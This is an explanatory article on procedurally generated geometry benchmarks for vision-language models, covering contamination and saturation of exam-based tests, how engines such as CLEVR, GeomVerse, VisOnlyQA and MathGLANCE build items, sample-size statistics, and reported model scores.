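# Procedurally generated benchmarks for testing vision-language models on geometry diagrams

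## What a generated geometry test is and what it is meant to fix

A procedurally generated geometry benchmark is a test made by a computer program. The program composes a geometric figure at random, draws it, writes a question about it, and computes the correct answer from the numbers used to draw it. Researchers give these tests to vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. A diagram with its question and correct answer is called an item, and the program that makes the items is called a generation engine.

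For many other geometry tests for AI, researchers copied the problems from school exams and textbooks. These tests are still widely used, but copies of the problems end up in models' training data, and the best models score so high on some tests that the results barely distinguish between them any more.

### Reading the figure and reasoning from it

A geometry question might show a triangle with two angles marked 50° and 60° and ask for the third. In a common VLM design, a vision encoder (a neural network for images) turns the picture into lists of numbers. A small adapter converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model combines them with the text of the question to write the reply.

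Getting the right answer, 70°, takes two skills. The model must read the figure by finding the corners and seeing which number belongs to which angle. It must also reason from what it read, using the fact that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° to work out that 180 − 50 − 60 = 70. A wrong final answer alone does not show which skill failed. For example, a model that misreads the 50 as a 30 but reasons correctly will answer 90°.

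Models often fail at both skills. In the survey *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning*, Cho, Qin and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors that GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model, made on maths problems with diagrams. Most came from misreading and bad reasoning. They also note that vision encoders that work well on natural images do badly on geometry diagrams, where sharp lines and small symbols convey the meaning.

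*StateSight* (Lin, 2026) reports newer results from a generated benchmark of three spatial puzzles: folding a flat net into a cube, counting the blocks in a tower, and counting the connected regions in a grid. Of 180 answers with written derivations from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 64 were correct. In 72 the model had misread the image, and in 41 it had followed a wrong procedure. The split between these two kinds of error is rough, because a program sorted the answers and a written derivation may not match what the model computed internally.

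### The exam and textbook collections

*GeoQA* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) contains 4,998 multiple-choice problems from Chinese middle-school exams, collected from two education websites, with 754 set aside for testing. Most ask for an angle or a length. The team left out problems that needed more than four calculation steps. *Inter-GPS* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduced Geometry3K, which has 3,002 problems from two high-school textbooks, 601 of them for testing. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) combines 6,141 questions from 28 older image collections and three new ones. Four of the older collections consist of geometry problems, and the team took at most 400 items from each.

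Some of these datasets depend on the diagram more than others. Fewer than 1% of Geometry3K problems can be solved without it, while GeoQA problems give more of the information in the text. Chen and colleagues asked ten students from the top 1% of China's university entrance exam to solve GeoQA problems, first from the text alone, sketching their own figures, and then with the real diagrams. Their accuracy rose from 63.0% to 92.3%. A text-only program in the same study reached 54.4%, and adding the diagram to its input lowered that to 52.5%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so a system could score well above chance on GeoQA without being able to read figures.

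### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, distinguish two routes. A question's text can appear in the plain text used to train a language model, or the question and its image can appear together in the image-and-text data of a later training stage. Exam problems are open to both because they were on public websites, with worked solutions, before anyone made a benchmark of them. The MathVista team kept the answers to 5,141 of its 6,141 items private to guard against contamination, but this does not help when the answers were already public at the original source.

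*20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026) checked an open training corpus for leaked items from 62 benchmarks. DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, counted a training document as a leak only if both its image and its text closely matched a test item. An image match alone was not enough because the same image with a different question is legitimate training data, and a text match alone was not enough because a stock question about a chart's title fits thousands of charts. By this rule, 0.064% of the corpus overlapped with MathVista, the second-highest share among the benchmarks. The corpus DatologyAI started from has about ten million samples, so 0.064% is about 6,400 samples, slightly more than the number of questions in MathVista. Several documents can match one question, so this does not show that the whole test leaked.

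Cho and colleagues describe a more direct way for benchmark material to leak into training. Developers have built several widely used geometry training sets by rewording and expanding problems from Geometry3K and an enlarged version of GeoQA. These sets draw on the training portions of the two collections, so they don't necessarily contain test items, but they do contain the same sort of diagram in the same style. The survey marks MathVista as leaked for similar reasons.

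The best evidence of how leaked images affect scores comes from general image benchmarks. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) found in *FineVision* that between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images in three open training sets also appear in common benchmarks. When they removed those images and retrained the same small model, its scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points. Some of that drop may come from losing useful training examples, since they matched only images and a matching image can come with a different question. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports leaked images in pretraining data for every benchmark it covers.

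Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately contaminated Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model. They trained it for three passes on the test items of MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about images, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 99%. Then they altered the pictures so that a different option became the correct one. On the altered items the clean model scored 78% and the contaminated one 56%. Three passes over an entire test is much more exposure than an accidental leak, but the experiment suggests the remedy that generated benchmarks rely on. They change the figure so that the right answer changes too, and a memorised answer no longer helps.

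### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. The evidence for saturation is thinner. *GeoBench* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that some models have surpassed human performance on GeoQA but gives no score. If human performance there means the students' 92.3%, those models are less than eight points below the maximum.

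On MathVista the human score is much lower, 60.3%, and comes from crowd workers who had 20 minutes for five questions. Cho and colleagues report that one eight-billion-parameter model, Chimera-8B, scores 64.9%. That is still far from the maximum, and its lead over the human score probably reflects the crowd workers more than the test. (The discussion of GeoSym below includes scores of 2026 models on the established benchmarks.) Researchers still use the old collections. *GeoFocus* (2026), for example, uses GeoQA and Geometry3K in its experiments and describes both as widely used.

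### How an engine makes an item

One response to ageing tests is to keep replacing the questions, as *MMBench-Live* (2026) does for general image questions. A generation engine automates this. Lin lists the parts such an engine needs: a space of possible figures, a renderer that turns the stored description of a figure into an image, a function that computes the answer, a sentence template, and a parser that extracts the answer from the model's reply. A tiny engine that generates questions about which of two segments is longer can show how these parts fit together.

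The generator starts by picking four random points on a grid of 10 by 10 units, say A = (1, 2), B = (5, 5), C = (2, 8) and D = (8, 8), and joins A to B and C to D. A single number, the seed, fixes all the random choices, so anyone can reproduce an item from its seed or change the seed to get a new one.

Next, the engine checks that the segments don't cross, the letters fit inside the picture, and the two lengths differ by enough to see. If D had been at (7, 8), both segments would have been 5 units long and the question would have had no answer. The engine discards any figure that fails these checks and samples again.

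Then it computes the answer. AB has length √(4² + 3²) = 5 and CD has length 6, so the answer is CD. This computed answer is called the ground truth, and nobody had to look at the picture to get it. For GeoQA, by contrast, more than ten trained college students wrote solution programs by hand, and one of the authors double-checked each program.

The engine then puts the two segment names into its template, "Which segment is longer, __ or __?" Finally, it renders the figure at 50 pixels per unit, so the image shows one line 250 pixels long and another 300 pixels long, with a letter at each end.

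Another check is whether the answers are balanced across many seeds. If CD were longer in 70% of the items, a model could score 70% by always answering "CD", without looking at the diagrams. The score for always giving the most common answer is called the constant-answer baseline, and a good engine keeps it low by balancing the answers.

A fresh seed gives an item that almost certainly did not exist when the developer trained the model, and so could not have leaked. The template and the drawing style can still leak, and a developer can train on the engine's own output. To counter saturation, the engine can make items harder by bringing the two lengths closer together, adding segments, or increasing the depth, which is the number of dependent steps needed to reach the answer. GeomVerse, a benchmark that builds problems backwards from formulas, also increases depth.

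Generated diagrams tend to look less realistic. Cho and colleagues rated eleven benchmarks on whether the diagrams look realistic, whether the items are free of leakage, and whether a solver needs both the diagram and the text. None meets all three criteria. GeomVerse and VisOnlyQA, which use synthetic diagrams, are rated free of leakage but not realistic, because synthetic drawings often lack details that real ones have, such as the small marks for parallel lines. MathVista is rated realistic but not free of leakage.

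### CLEVR

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier version of this design outside geometry. It tested models on pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and was meant to stop them from answering without looking at the picture. In previous collections of questions about photographs, a model could learn to answer "snow" when asked what covers the ground, because people mostly ask that question when there is snow.

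The engine samples a scene of three to ten objects, each with a random shape, size, colour, material and position. It ensures that no objects intersect and that each is at least partly visible. A 3D graphics program then renders the scene.

Each question is a small program that runs on the stored description of the scene. "How many red things are there?" corresponds to `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`, which takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The engine has 90 families of such programs, with about four wordings for each. It skips questions that have no single answer, such as the colour of "the cube" in a scene with several, and questions that can be answered while ignoring part of the wording. It then discards questions until the answers within each family are roughly evenly distributed.

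CLEVR has 100,000 images and nearly a million questions, and the balancing worked. A model given only the questions scored about 50% on size, 12.5% on colour, 50% on material and 33.3% on shape, which matches random guessing among the two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes.

Johnson and colleagues also warned that someone who knew the rules of CLEVR's small world could write a program that did well on it and failed everywhere else. They therefore advised using CLEVR alongside other datasets and did not treat a high score as a goal in itself.

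### How many items a test needs

An engine can make as many items as anyone wants, and the number matters. Suppose a model has probability p of getting a random item right. The result on one item, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), so the average over n independent items has the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 0.5, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for 10 items and 1.6 points for 1,000. It is 1.8 points for the 754 test items of GeoQA and 2.0 for the 601 of Geometry3K. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. As a rule of thumb, the measured score lies within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

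In Lin's test, GPT-5.5 solved 59.3% of 300 cube-net items, with a 95% interval from 53.7% to 64.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 53.3% of the same items, and 63.3% of a subset of 30 when Lin also asked for a derivation. The standard error with 30 items is about 9 points, so the gain could be due to chance, and Lin warns against attributing it to the prompt.

The formula also shows why saturated tests are of little use. Two models that score 95% and 96% on Geometry3K differ by six items, while the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points if we treat the two scores as independent. With an exam collection, the only way to get more items of the same kind is to find more exams.

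The formula assumes independent items, but generated items are not always independent. CLEVR has about ten questions per picture, and a model that misreads a picture may get several of them wrong, so ten questions about one picture carry less information than one question about each of ten pictures.

Adding more items reduces only sampling error. The p in the formula is the model's accuracy on the test distribution, which is the range of items an engine can produce and how often it produces each kind. If the segment engine drew only horizontal lines, a million items would measure a model's accuracy on horizontal lines to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but they wouldn't show how well it compares slanted lines or the lines in a scanned exam paper.

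## GeomVerse: problems built backwards from formulas

Most school geometry problems chain several formulas, and an engine that draws a random figure first has little control over how many. *GeomVerse* (Kazemi, Alvari and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with the formula that produces the final answer. Its engine then hides some of that formula's inputs and adds new shapes from which a solver can recover them.

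### Depth, width and distractors

The team, mostly from Google Research, borrowed the design from tests of logical deduction. These tests give facts, such as a and b, and rules, such as "a and b imply d" and "d implies e", so proving e takes two steps. In a geometry problem, the stated lengths, angles and areas are the facts and the formulas are the rules. Geometry is harder because the solver has to know the formulas, which the question doesn't state, and has to do a calculation at every step.

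If a right triangle has legs 5 and 12, the Pythagorean theorem gives the hypotenuse, √(25 + 144) = 13, in one step, so the problem has depth 1. If the problem instead omits the 12 but says that a square attached to that leg has area 144, the solver must first find the leg, √144 = 12, and then the hypotenuse, so the depth is 2.

Width is the largest number of branches in the solution. In the depth-2 problem above it is 1, because the solution is a single chain. If the problem also replaces the 5 with a square of area 25 on that leg, the solver has to find both legs before using the theorem. The width is then 2, while the depth is still 2.

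A distractor is information that the solution doesn't need. Writing the 12 back on the triangle while keeping the square returns the problem to depth 1 and makes the square and its area distractors.

### The algorithm

The engine selects from 12 shapes and 68 formulas. Some shapes are ordinary, such as squares, trapezoids and sectors, and others are compound, such as a rectangle with a semicircle cut out of one side. Each formula belongs to one shape and computes one output from certain inputs. The engine also treats a pair of complementary angles and a pair of supplementary angles as special shapes with one formula each.

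A procedure named BackwardGenerate builds the problem. It is recursive, meaning that it calls itself to deal with each missing value. Each call receives the side or angle where the new shape must attach, the type of quantity the new formula must produce (a length, an angle, an area or a perimeter), and a counter d for the number of further layers to add. It then works as follows:

1. Pick a random shape and one of its formulas, and repeat until the formula's output has the required type. If d is above 0, the formula must also have at least one input that is a side or an angle, because shapes can share only sides and angles.
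2. Attach the shape to the figure at the shared side or angle.
3. If d is 0, assign random values to all the formula's inputs, state them in the problem and stop.
4. If d is above 0, withhold one input that is a side or an angle. With a set probability, called p_branch, withhold a second one too. Assign random values to the other inputs and state them in the problem.
5. For each withheld input, call the procedure again with the counter at d − 1.

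For the triangle problem, the engine's first call has the type "length" and d = 1. It picks a right triangle and the formula for the hypotenuse, sets one leg to 5 and leaves the other unlabelled. The second call has the type "length" and d = 0. It picks a square and the formula side = √area, attaches the square to the unlabelled leg and sets the area to 144. The problem gives 5 and 144 and asks for the hypotenuse. Because the engine has recorded every formula and shared side, it can run the formulas from the last one picked to the first to produce the ground truth and a worked solution.

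Step 1 also shows why this problem can't grow to depth 3. The square's only input is its area, which no other shape can share. To go deeper, the engine would need a shape such as a rectangle of area 96 whose other side is 8. It could then leave out that length and attach a third shape to that side.

Random values can produce impossible figures, such as a right triangle with a leg longer than its hypotenuse. The engine checks for such cases and samples new values. If values already derived from other shapes leave no sensible choice, the engine discards the problem and starts again.

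A longer example in the appendix to Kazemi and colleagues' paper shows depth and width together. The task is to find the area of a rectangle with one side of 10. The other side is also a leg of a right triangle, but neither the triangle's hypotenuse nor the angle opposite that leg is given. A semicircle of perimeter 20 sits on the hypotenuse, and an angle of 120° lies next to the missing angle. The missing angle is therefore 180 − 120 = 60°, and the hypotenuse is 20/(1 + π/2) ≈ 7.78. The leg is then 7.78 × sin 60° ≈ 6.74, and the area is about 67.4. The solution has depth 3 but uses four formulas because it branches. The example's text mistakenly calls the two neighbouring angles complementary (adding up to 90°) instead of supplementary.

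### What a tree of shapes leaves out

Each figure is a tree in which every shape after the first connects to one earlier shape, its parent, by a single side or angle. Given the right shapes and formulas, the procedure can generate any problem of this form that a solver can work through from the outermost shapes inwards. The engine rejects figures with overlapping shapes because nobody checks each figure for legibility.

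Kazemi and colleagues give an example of a problem that GeomVerse cannot generate. A line from B to a point D on side AC splits triangle ABC into two smaller triangles, and the solver must find some property of the whole triangle from the two parts. The whole triangle overlaps its parts, so the figure is not a tree. Requiring a tree also rules out much of school geometry, including similar triangles made by a line parallel to the base, angles inscribed in a circle, and the crossing diagonals of a parallelogram. The engine's designers could add the split triangle as another compound shape, but they would have to do the same for every such configuration.

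The problems also never require an idea such as drawing an extra line. A solver who knows the formulas can always reach the answer by calculating from the stated values. The GeomVerse paper therefore describes the benchmark as a test of following a deduction, not of creativity.

### Text, figures and the 3% tolerance

The engine writes each problem in two versions. One puts all the information in the text, which makes it possible to test language models without image input. The other splits the information between text and figure. In one sample of this version, the text states that the right triangle ACD has area 106 and asks for the area of the right triangle ABC. Only the figure shows the lengths 14 and 15, so the problem can't be solved without it. The solver finds the shared leg, 2 × 106/14 = 15.14, and then the area, 15.14 × 15/2 = 113.55.

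Rounding complicates the scoring. In another sample, a triangle with perimeter 33 has a circular sector on each of two sides. Both sectors have an angle of 75°, their areas are 157 and 56.52, and the question asks for the third side. The worked solution rounds every intermediate result to two decimals, so that 75/360 becomes 0.21, and arrives at 8.33. Without the intermediate rounding the answer is 8.21. The team therefore counts a prediction p as correct if it lies within 3% of the stored answer y:

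0.97 y ≤ p ≤ 1.03 y.

For y = 8.33, this accepts any answer from 8.08 to 8.58. GeomVerse also excludes every item in which rounding alone shifted the answer by more than 3%.

The team generated all possible depth-1 problems and checked them by hand. Ten well-educated people then looked for faults in 100 problems of various depths. The team fixed the faults, and some of the authors checked 100 new problems to make sure that none remained. Even if this last check found no faults, a small share of problems could still be faulty. If 3% were, a sample of 100 would contain no faulty problems about one time in twenty.

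### The 2023 results by depth

GeomVerse tested two VLMs, GPT-4V and Google's PaLI, and one text-only language model, Google's PaLM 2 Large. The prompts for PaLM 2 and the largest PaLI, which has 55 billion parameters, included four worked examples. A smaller PaLI with 5 billion parameters was fine-tuned, or trained further, on 10,000 generated problems, with one copy trained to give only the answer and another to write out the whole solution. Every model except GPT-4V answered 1,000 items per condition.

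*GeoCoder* (Sharma, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up co-authored by Kazemi, lists the main scores in figures and adds the team's own systems. Two are versions of LLaVA 1.5, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. One was trained to write solutions in words. The other, also called GeoCoder, was trained to write a Python program that calls ready-made geometry functions, so that the computer does the arithmetic.

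| Solver | Preparation | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | none | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| GPT-4V | none | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| PaLI 55B | four worked examples in the prompt | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| PaLI 5B | fine-tuned on answers | 22.8% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| PaLI 5B | fine-tuned on solutions | 69.5% | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | fine-tuned on solutions | 82% | 64% | 42% |
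| GeoCoder 7B | fine-tuned on programs | 95.0% | 77.5% | 60.1% |

The scores in the first two rows come from very few problems. GPT-4V answered ten problems per depth, which the team graded by hand, so its scores represent seven, zero and zero correct answers. A model with a true accuracy of 26% would get all ten problems wrong about one time in twenty, so GPT-4V may have been able to solve a fair number of depth-2 problems. Four people attempted 20 problems per depth between them, which gives their scores a standard error of 9 to 11 points. Their mistakes included forgetting to convert between degrees and radians, using wrong formulas and making unjustified assumptions.

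PaLM 2, given the problems entirely in text, solved some of those at depths 2 and 3, while PaLI 55B solved almost none at any depth. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a hint that language models reason better than VLMs. The comparison can't establish this, because the two models differ in much more than whether they take images.

Some of the fall in accuracy with depth is expected because deeper problems take more steps. If a solver gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a chain of d steps right with probability q^d. Given the human score of 80% at depth 1, this formula predicts 64% and 51% at depths 2 and 3, close to the measured 65% and 55%. The models' accuracy falls faster. GeoCoder scores 95% at depth 1, so the formula predicts 90% and 86%, far above its measured 77.5% and 60.1%. Branches add extra formulas, but at 95% per step it would take about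 ten steps for accuracy to fall to 60%. Larger figures must therefore make the individual steps harder, perhaps because there are more shapes and numbers to tell apart, or because the model has to plan the order of the steps.

The same LLaVA model gained 13 points at depth 1 and 18 at depth 3 when it wrote programs instead of worked solutions, which shows how much of the models' trouble was calculation and recall of formulas. Of GeoCoder's 1,000 programs for depth-3 problems, 34 still crashed and 365 ran but gave a wrong answer. Wrong answers can come from misread figures, badly chosen formulas or faulty plans, and Sharma and colleagues do not separate these causes.

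By contrast, the accuracy of PaLI 5B fine-tuned on answers alone hardly changed between depth 2 and depth 3. The model did much better on questions about angles than on others, and Kazemi and colleagues suspect that it estimated some angles from the drawing without solving the problem. Some of these estimates would count as correct, since the scoring rule accepts anything from 58.2° to 61.8° for an angle of 60°. Estimating by eye also gets no harder as the chain of formulas grows, which would fit the similar accuracy at both depths.

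The team also checked whether correct answers came from correct reasoning, using up to 20 exactly right answers per model and depth. At depth 1 the reasoning was always sound. At depth 3 it was sound in 8 of 9 cases for PaLM 2 and in 16 of 20 for PaLI 5B fine-tuned on solutions. In most faulty cases the model skipped an intermediate calculation but still used the correct result.

### Other ways to make the problems harder

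Increasing width reduced accuracy much less than increasing depth. GeomVerse tested width on depth-2 problems with p_branch set to 0, 0.5 and 1, and accuracy fell in several cases, most clearly for PaLM 2. The test varied width less than these settings suggest, because only 30 of the 68 formulas have more than one side or angle among their inputs. Even at p_branch = 1, many problems were still simple chains.

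GeomVerse tested the effect of distractors by taking depth-2 problems and stating the hidden value, which leaves a depth-1 problem with an unnecessary shape attached. All models scored well below their results on ordinary depth-1 problems, and the fine-tuned PaLI models did about as badly as when the value was hidden. They may have learned to work through every shape in the figure and kept doing so even when the value they needed was given.

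The fine-tuned models coped well with changes in line width and colour opacity but not in font size. Font size matters because GeomVerse figures mainly supply printed numbers and show which side or angle each one belongs to. A model that can't read the labels is missing data it needs, whereas fainter colours leave the shape unchanged.

Replacing numbers with expressions also lowered accuracy, although it adds only one linear equation. One sample labels the angles of a triangle 2x + 50, 2x + 35 and 5x + 50. The solver has to set their sum equal to 180°, find x = 5 and then compute the requested angle, 75°. The drop was largest for PaLI fine-tuned on solutions.

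### Unfamiliar shapes and textbook problems

To test whether the fine-tuned model had learned geometry or only GeomVerse's particular shapes, the team trained a new copy on seven shapes: the square, right triangle, trapezoid, semicircle, rectangle plus equilateral triangle, rectangle minus semicircle, and square minus circle. Its accuracy was much lower on problems containing at least one other shape than on problems made only of these seven, even though every left-out shape closely resembled one in the training set.

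Kazemi and colleagues classified a few failures by hand, using problems with both familiar and unfamiliar shapes. Calculation errors were the most common, followed by misunderstood shapes, such as a sector mistaken for a triangle. PaLM 2, which received no figure, most often failed because it planned the steps badly. These rankings come from five problems per depth for each model, so the order could easily change with a larger sample.

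GeomVerse also tests whether training on its problems helps with real school textbook problems, taken from Geometry3K. PaLI scored higher on these after fine-tuning on GeomVerse answers than with a few examples in the prompt, and higher still after fine-tuning on GeomVerse solutions. All the scores were low, including that of a copy fine-tuned on Geometry3K itself.

So some of what a model learns from generated figures carries over to textbook ones, which makes GeomVerse useful for training. But later results suggest that a model's GeomVerse score often doesn't predict its score on textbook problems.

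### The released file as training data

The public release is a fixed dataset. Sharma and colleagues describe 10,000 training problems and 3,000 test problems, with 1,000 of the test problems at each depth. The training problems include worked solutions and figures written in TikZ, a language for describing drawings as text. Evaluations on the published test problems don't have the protection of a fresh seed. Later engines such as DynaMath make new variants for each test.

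Sharma and colleagues used GeomVerse's training problems to train GeoCoder. They had a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write five programs for each problem from its TikZ text, and kept the programs that gave the right answer. This left about 35,000 programs for 8,500 problems.

This kind of training changes what the score means, even without leaked test items, because the training and test problems use the same 12 shapes, 68 formulas and sentence templates. At low depth, the problems can even coincide, and the original team had to remove a few training problems whose solutions exactly matched test solutions.

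Fine-tuning on GeomVerse can raise scores on it substantially. For *VisuoThink*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 109 depth-2 GeomVerse problems at random, had a model rewrite the figures as Python drawing code, and dropped those with poor diagrams, which left 90. Reasoning step by step in text, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 11.1% of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14.4% and the open model Qwen2-VL-72B 5.6%. LLaVA 1.5, an older and much smaller model, scores 64% at depth 2 after fine-tuning on GeomVerse solutions. The items are not identical, but the gap is too wide to come from the choice of items alone. LLaVA 1.5 scores higher because it trained on problems from the same engine, not because it is better at geometry than GPT-4o.

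Fine-tuning helped much less on exam problems. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 on a large set derived from Geometry3K and GeoQA and tested it on GeoQA without the multiple-choice options. It scored 28.0% when it wrote solutions in words and 42.3% when it wrote programs. As reasons, they point to figures that are harder to interpret and training solutions that are short and often unclear.

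### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Tools raised the *VisuoThink* scores but didn't bring them near the human level. When the models could draw extra lines, run an equation solver and search through several reasoning paths, GPT-4o reached 28.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27.8% and Qwen2-VL-72B 25.6%. The paper's introduction mentions 48.5% on GeomVerse, but no score in its results table is that high.

Two months later an overlapping team used GeomVerse for both training and testing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GeometryZero*, trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on a mixture of GeomVerse and Geometry3K problems. They compared several reward schemes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM:

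| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GeomVerse | Geometry3K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.34% | 65.38% | 63.29% |
| Reward for correct answers | 13.58% | 73.46% | 81.23% |
| Extra reward for drawing lines, always | 9.35% | 72.39% | 78.46% |
| Extra reward for drawing lines, only where it helps | 15.84% | 74.68% | 83.64% |

In the third row, GeomVerse diverges from the other tests. Always rewarding the model for drawing extra lines raised its MathVista score by 15 points and its Geometry3K score by 7, but lowered its GeomVerse score by 2. The drop is small and could be noise, but it fits how the engine builds its problems. Every missing value in the tree of shapes follows from a formula, so a solver never needs an extra line.

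The 15.84% reached after training on GeomVerse problems is not directly comparable with LLaVA 1.5's 42% to 82%, because the two studies used different training methods and data mixtures, and their scores are not on a common scale. "Trained on GeomVerse" can evidently mean anything from a slight improvement to near mastery of the easiest problems, and a reader needs to know which before comparing two scores.

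*GeometryZero* also roughly tests how much of the difficulty comes from reading the figure, by giving a text-only model of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B, written descriptions instead of images. Before training, this model scored 14.76% on GeomVerse, against 11.34% for the vision-language version. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because the two are different models and the text-only score is the best of three attempts. For models of this size, most of the difficulty of GeomVerse seems to come after the figure has been read.

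There appear to be no published GeomVerse scores for the frontier models of 2026, but researchers still use the dataset to compare training methods. *Thinking with Constructions* (2026) tests versions of Qwen2.5-VL on GeomVerse, Geometry3K and a new set of problems that need extra lines, and reports an average of 55.76% for its best 7-billion-parameter model. That average is a poor guide to the GeomVerse score, because before training, the model scores almost six times as high on Geometry3K as on GeomVerse.

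## VisOnlyQA: reading questions computed from point coordinates

A wrong answer to a GeomVerse problem can come from a misread figure, a forgotten formula or an arithmetic error. *VisOnlyQA* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to test only figure reading. Its questions, such as whether a figure contains a triangle ABC or how long one segment is compared with another, can be answered by eye, with no theorem and almost no arithmetic.

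A team at Penn State University released VisOnlyQA in December 2024 and enlarged it in July 2025. For 900 test items, people wrote new questions about figures from existing datasets. For the other 700, programs drew the figures and computed the answers. Five geometry tasks appear in both sets, so you can compare how a model does on the same kind of question with generated figures and with exam figures.

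### Building a figure one construction at a time

Kamoi and colleagues based their engine on an open-source copy of AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system that proves olympiad geometry theorems. AlphaGeometry's developers needed random figures as training material, but a program that picks a figure's conditions freely can pick ones that contradict each other. For example, no triangle has AB = AC, an angle of 60° at A, and BC twice as long as AB, because the first two conditions make all three sides equal.

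Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, avoided this by adding one object at a time from a fixed list of constructions. The list includes constructions that add a point in line with others, the incentre of a triangle, or a point X that makes the angle ABX equal to a given number. Each construction defines a new object from existing ones, so it can't contradict an earlier step.

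A figure of this kind could come about as follows:

1. The engine starts with a triangle and places A = (0, 0), B = (14, 0) and C = (5, 12).
2. It picks the construction "foot of the perpendicular" and applies it to C and the side AB. The new point E must lie on AB, so its y-coordinate is 0, and CE must be at right angles to AB, so its x-coordinate is 5. E is therefore (5, 0), and the engine draws CE.
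3. It picks "midpoint" and applies it to BC, which gives D = (9.5, 6).
4. It joins D and E.

The engine stores the points and lines, renders the figure, and can now compute the answers to many questions. A length item might ask how long DE is compared with BC and offer five ratios. From the stored points,

DE = √((9.5 − 5)² + (6 − 0)²) = √56.25 = 7.5

BC = √((14 − 5)² + (0 − 12)²) = √225 = 15

so the answer is 0.5. A theorem about right triangles gives the same result, but the engine doesn't need it, and neither does someone who looks at the picture. The engine knows the ratio exactly while a viewer can only estimate it, so the five options have to lie well apart.

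The other tasks work the same way. The cosine of the angle at A is (14 × 5 + 0 × 12)/(14 × 13) ≈ 0.385, so the angle is about 67°. The area of ABC is ½ × |14 × 12 − 5 × 0| = 84. To decide whether the figure contains a triangle, the engine checks the stored lines. C, D and E form a triangle because a drawn line connects each pair, but A, C and D do not because no line connects A to D. Under the question's wording, the corners must be "explicitly connected in the figure", so imagined lines don't count.

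Construction sampling produces figures that GeomVerse cannot. Here, the line CE splits ABC into two smaller triangles, which GeomVerse's tree of shapes does not allow. However, the engine cannot control depth, the number of steps a school problem about the figure would take. This doesn't matter for reading questions.

### The engine behind MathGLANCE

In *MATHGLANCE*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar engine for their own benchmark. The engine draws from 16 shapes and 10 relations, such as parallel, tangent and angle bisector. A verifier then checks each combination against hand-written rules. For example, it rejects an intersection of two parallel lines, or the trisection of an angle that the figure doesn't contain yet.

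The engine computes the points of the basic shapes first, then adds whatever each relation requires. It saves the names, corners and relations of all shapes, along with each shape's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around it. For the triangle ABC above, the box would run from (0, 0) to (14, 12). The boxes allow questions about where a shape is, which VisOnlyQA does not include. The model must answer with the coordinates of the box's top-left and bottom-right corners.

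The engine can also make figures harder to read by adding random noise, scribbles or the small wedge marks that indicate equal angles. For multiple-choice questions, it picks wrong options from the same pools. Some resemble the right answer, such as an isosceles triangle in place of an equilateral one, while others, such as a circle, are very different.

MathGLANCE has 1,609 questions about 1,198 images. About two thirds of the images are plane figures from the engine, and the rest are 3D scenes and graphs from older generated datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worst on the plane figures. It named 56.2% of the shapes correctly, counted correctly 51.3% of the time and identified 52.0% of the relations, but located only 18.5% of the shapes. The older Qwen2-VL-72B, about ten times as large, located 17.4%. These low location scores may partly reflect the answer format, since a model could perceive a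 triangle accurately but be bad at turning its position into four numbers. VisOnlyQA avoids this problem by using multiple choice throughout.

### What is in VisOnlyQA

The 900 items on existing figures use geometry diagrams from MathVista, which took them from Geometry3K and other collections. They also use chemical structures and charts from three other datasets. A PhD student wrote each question from a template, and another checked it. The annotators had the pictures but not the coordinates, so they judged lengths, angles and areas by eye.

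The 700 generated items cover five geometry tasks and two tasks on 3D scenes, which use images from CLEVR and a successor, SuperCLEVR. Each task has 100 items, except for two chemistry tasks with 50 each. A separate training set contains 70,000 generated items, 10,000 for each of the seven geometry and 3D tasks.

People find the items easy. Three people who had not written the questions scored 93.5% on a sample from the existing figures, and two people scored 95.0% on a sample from the generated ones. Most of their errors were slips, such as misreading the order of the letters. The 93.5% score comes from the first version of *VisOnlyQA*, when the set of existing figures had only 500 items, so it doesn't cover the items added later.

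### Guarding against lucky guesses

VisOnlyQA includes a negated version of every true-or-false question, with the opposite answer, so that always answering "True" scores no more than 50%. For example, "There is a triangle ABC in this figure" has a counterpart with "no triangle".

Adding negated questions doesn't stop a model from scoring well by assuming that every named triangle exists. If 70 of 100 named triangles were in the figures, the model would answer "True" to the original question and "False" to its negation, and be right both times in those 70 cases. The numbers of existing and nonexistent triangles must be balanced too, and Kamoi and colleagues told the annotators to write equal numbers of questions for each answer. They also shuffled the options of the multiple-choice questions.

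Guessing scores 50% on true-or-false questions and 20% on questions with five options. One chemistry task requires selecting all correct options out of four, which allows 16 possible answers, so guessing scores about 6%. Guessing scores 34.2% over all 900 items on existing figures and 30.5% over the 700 generated items.

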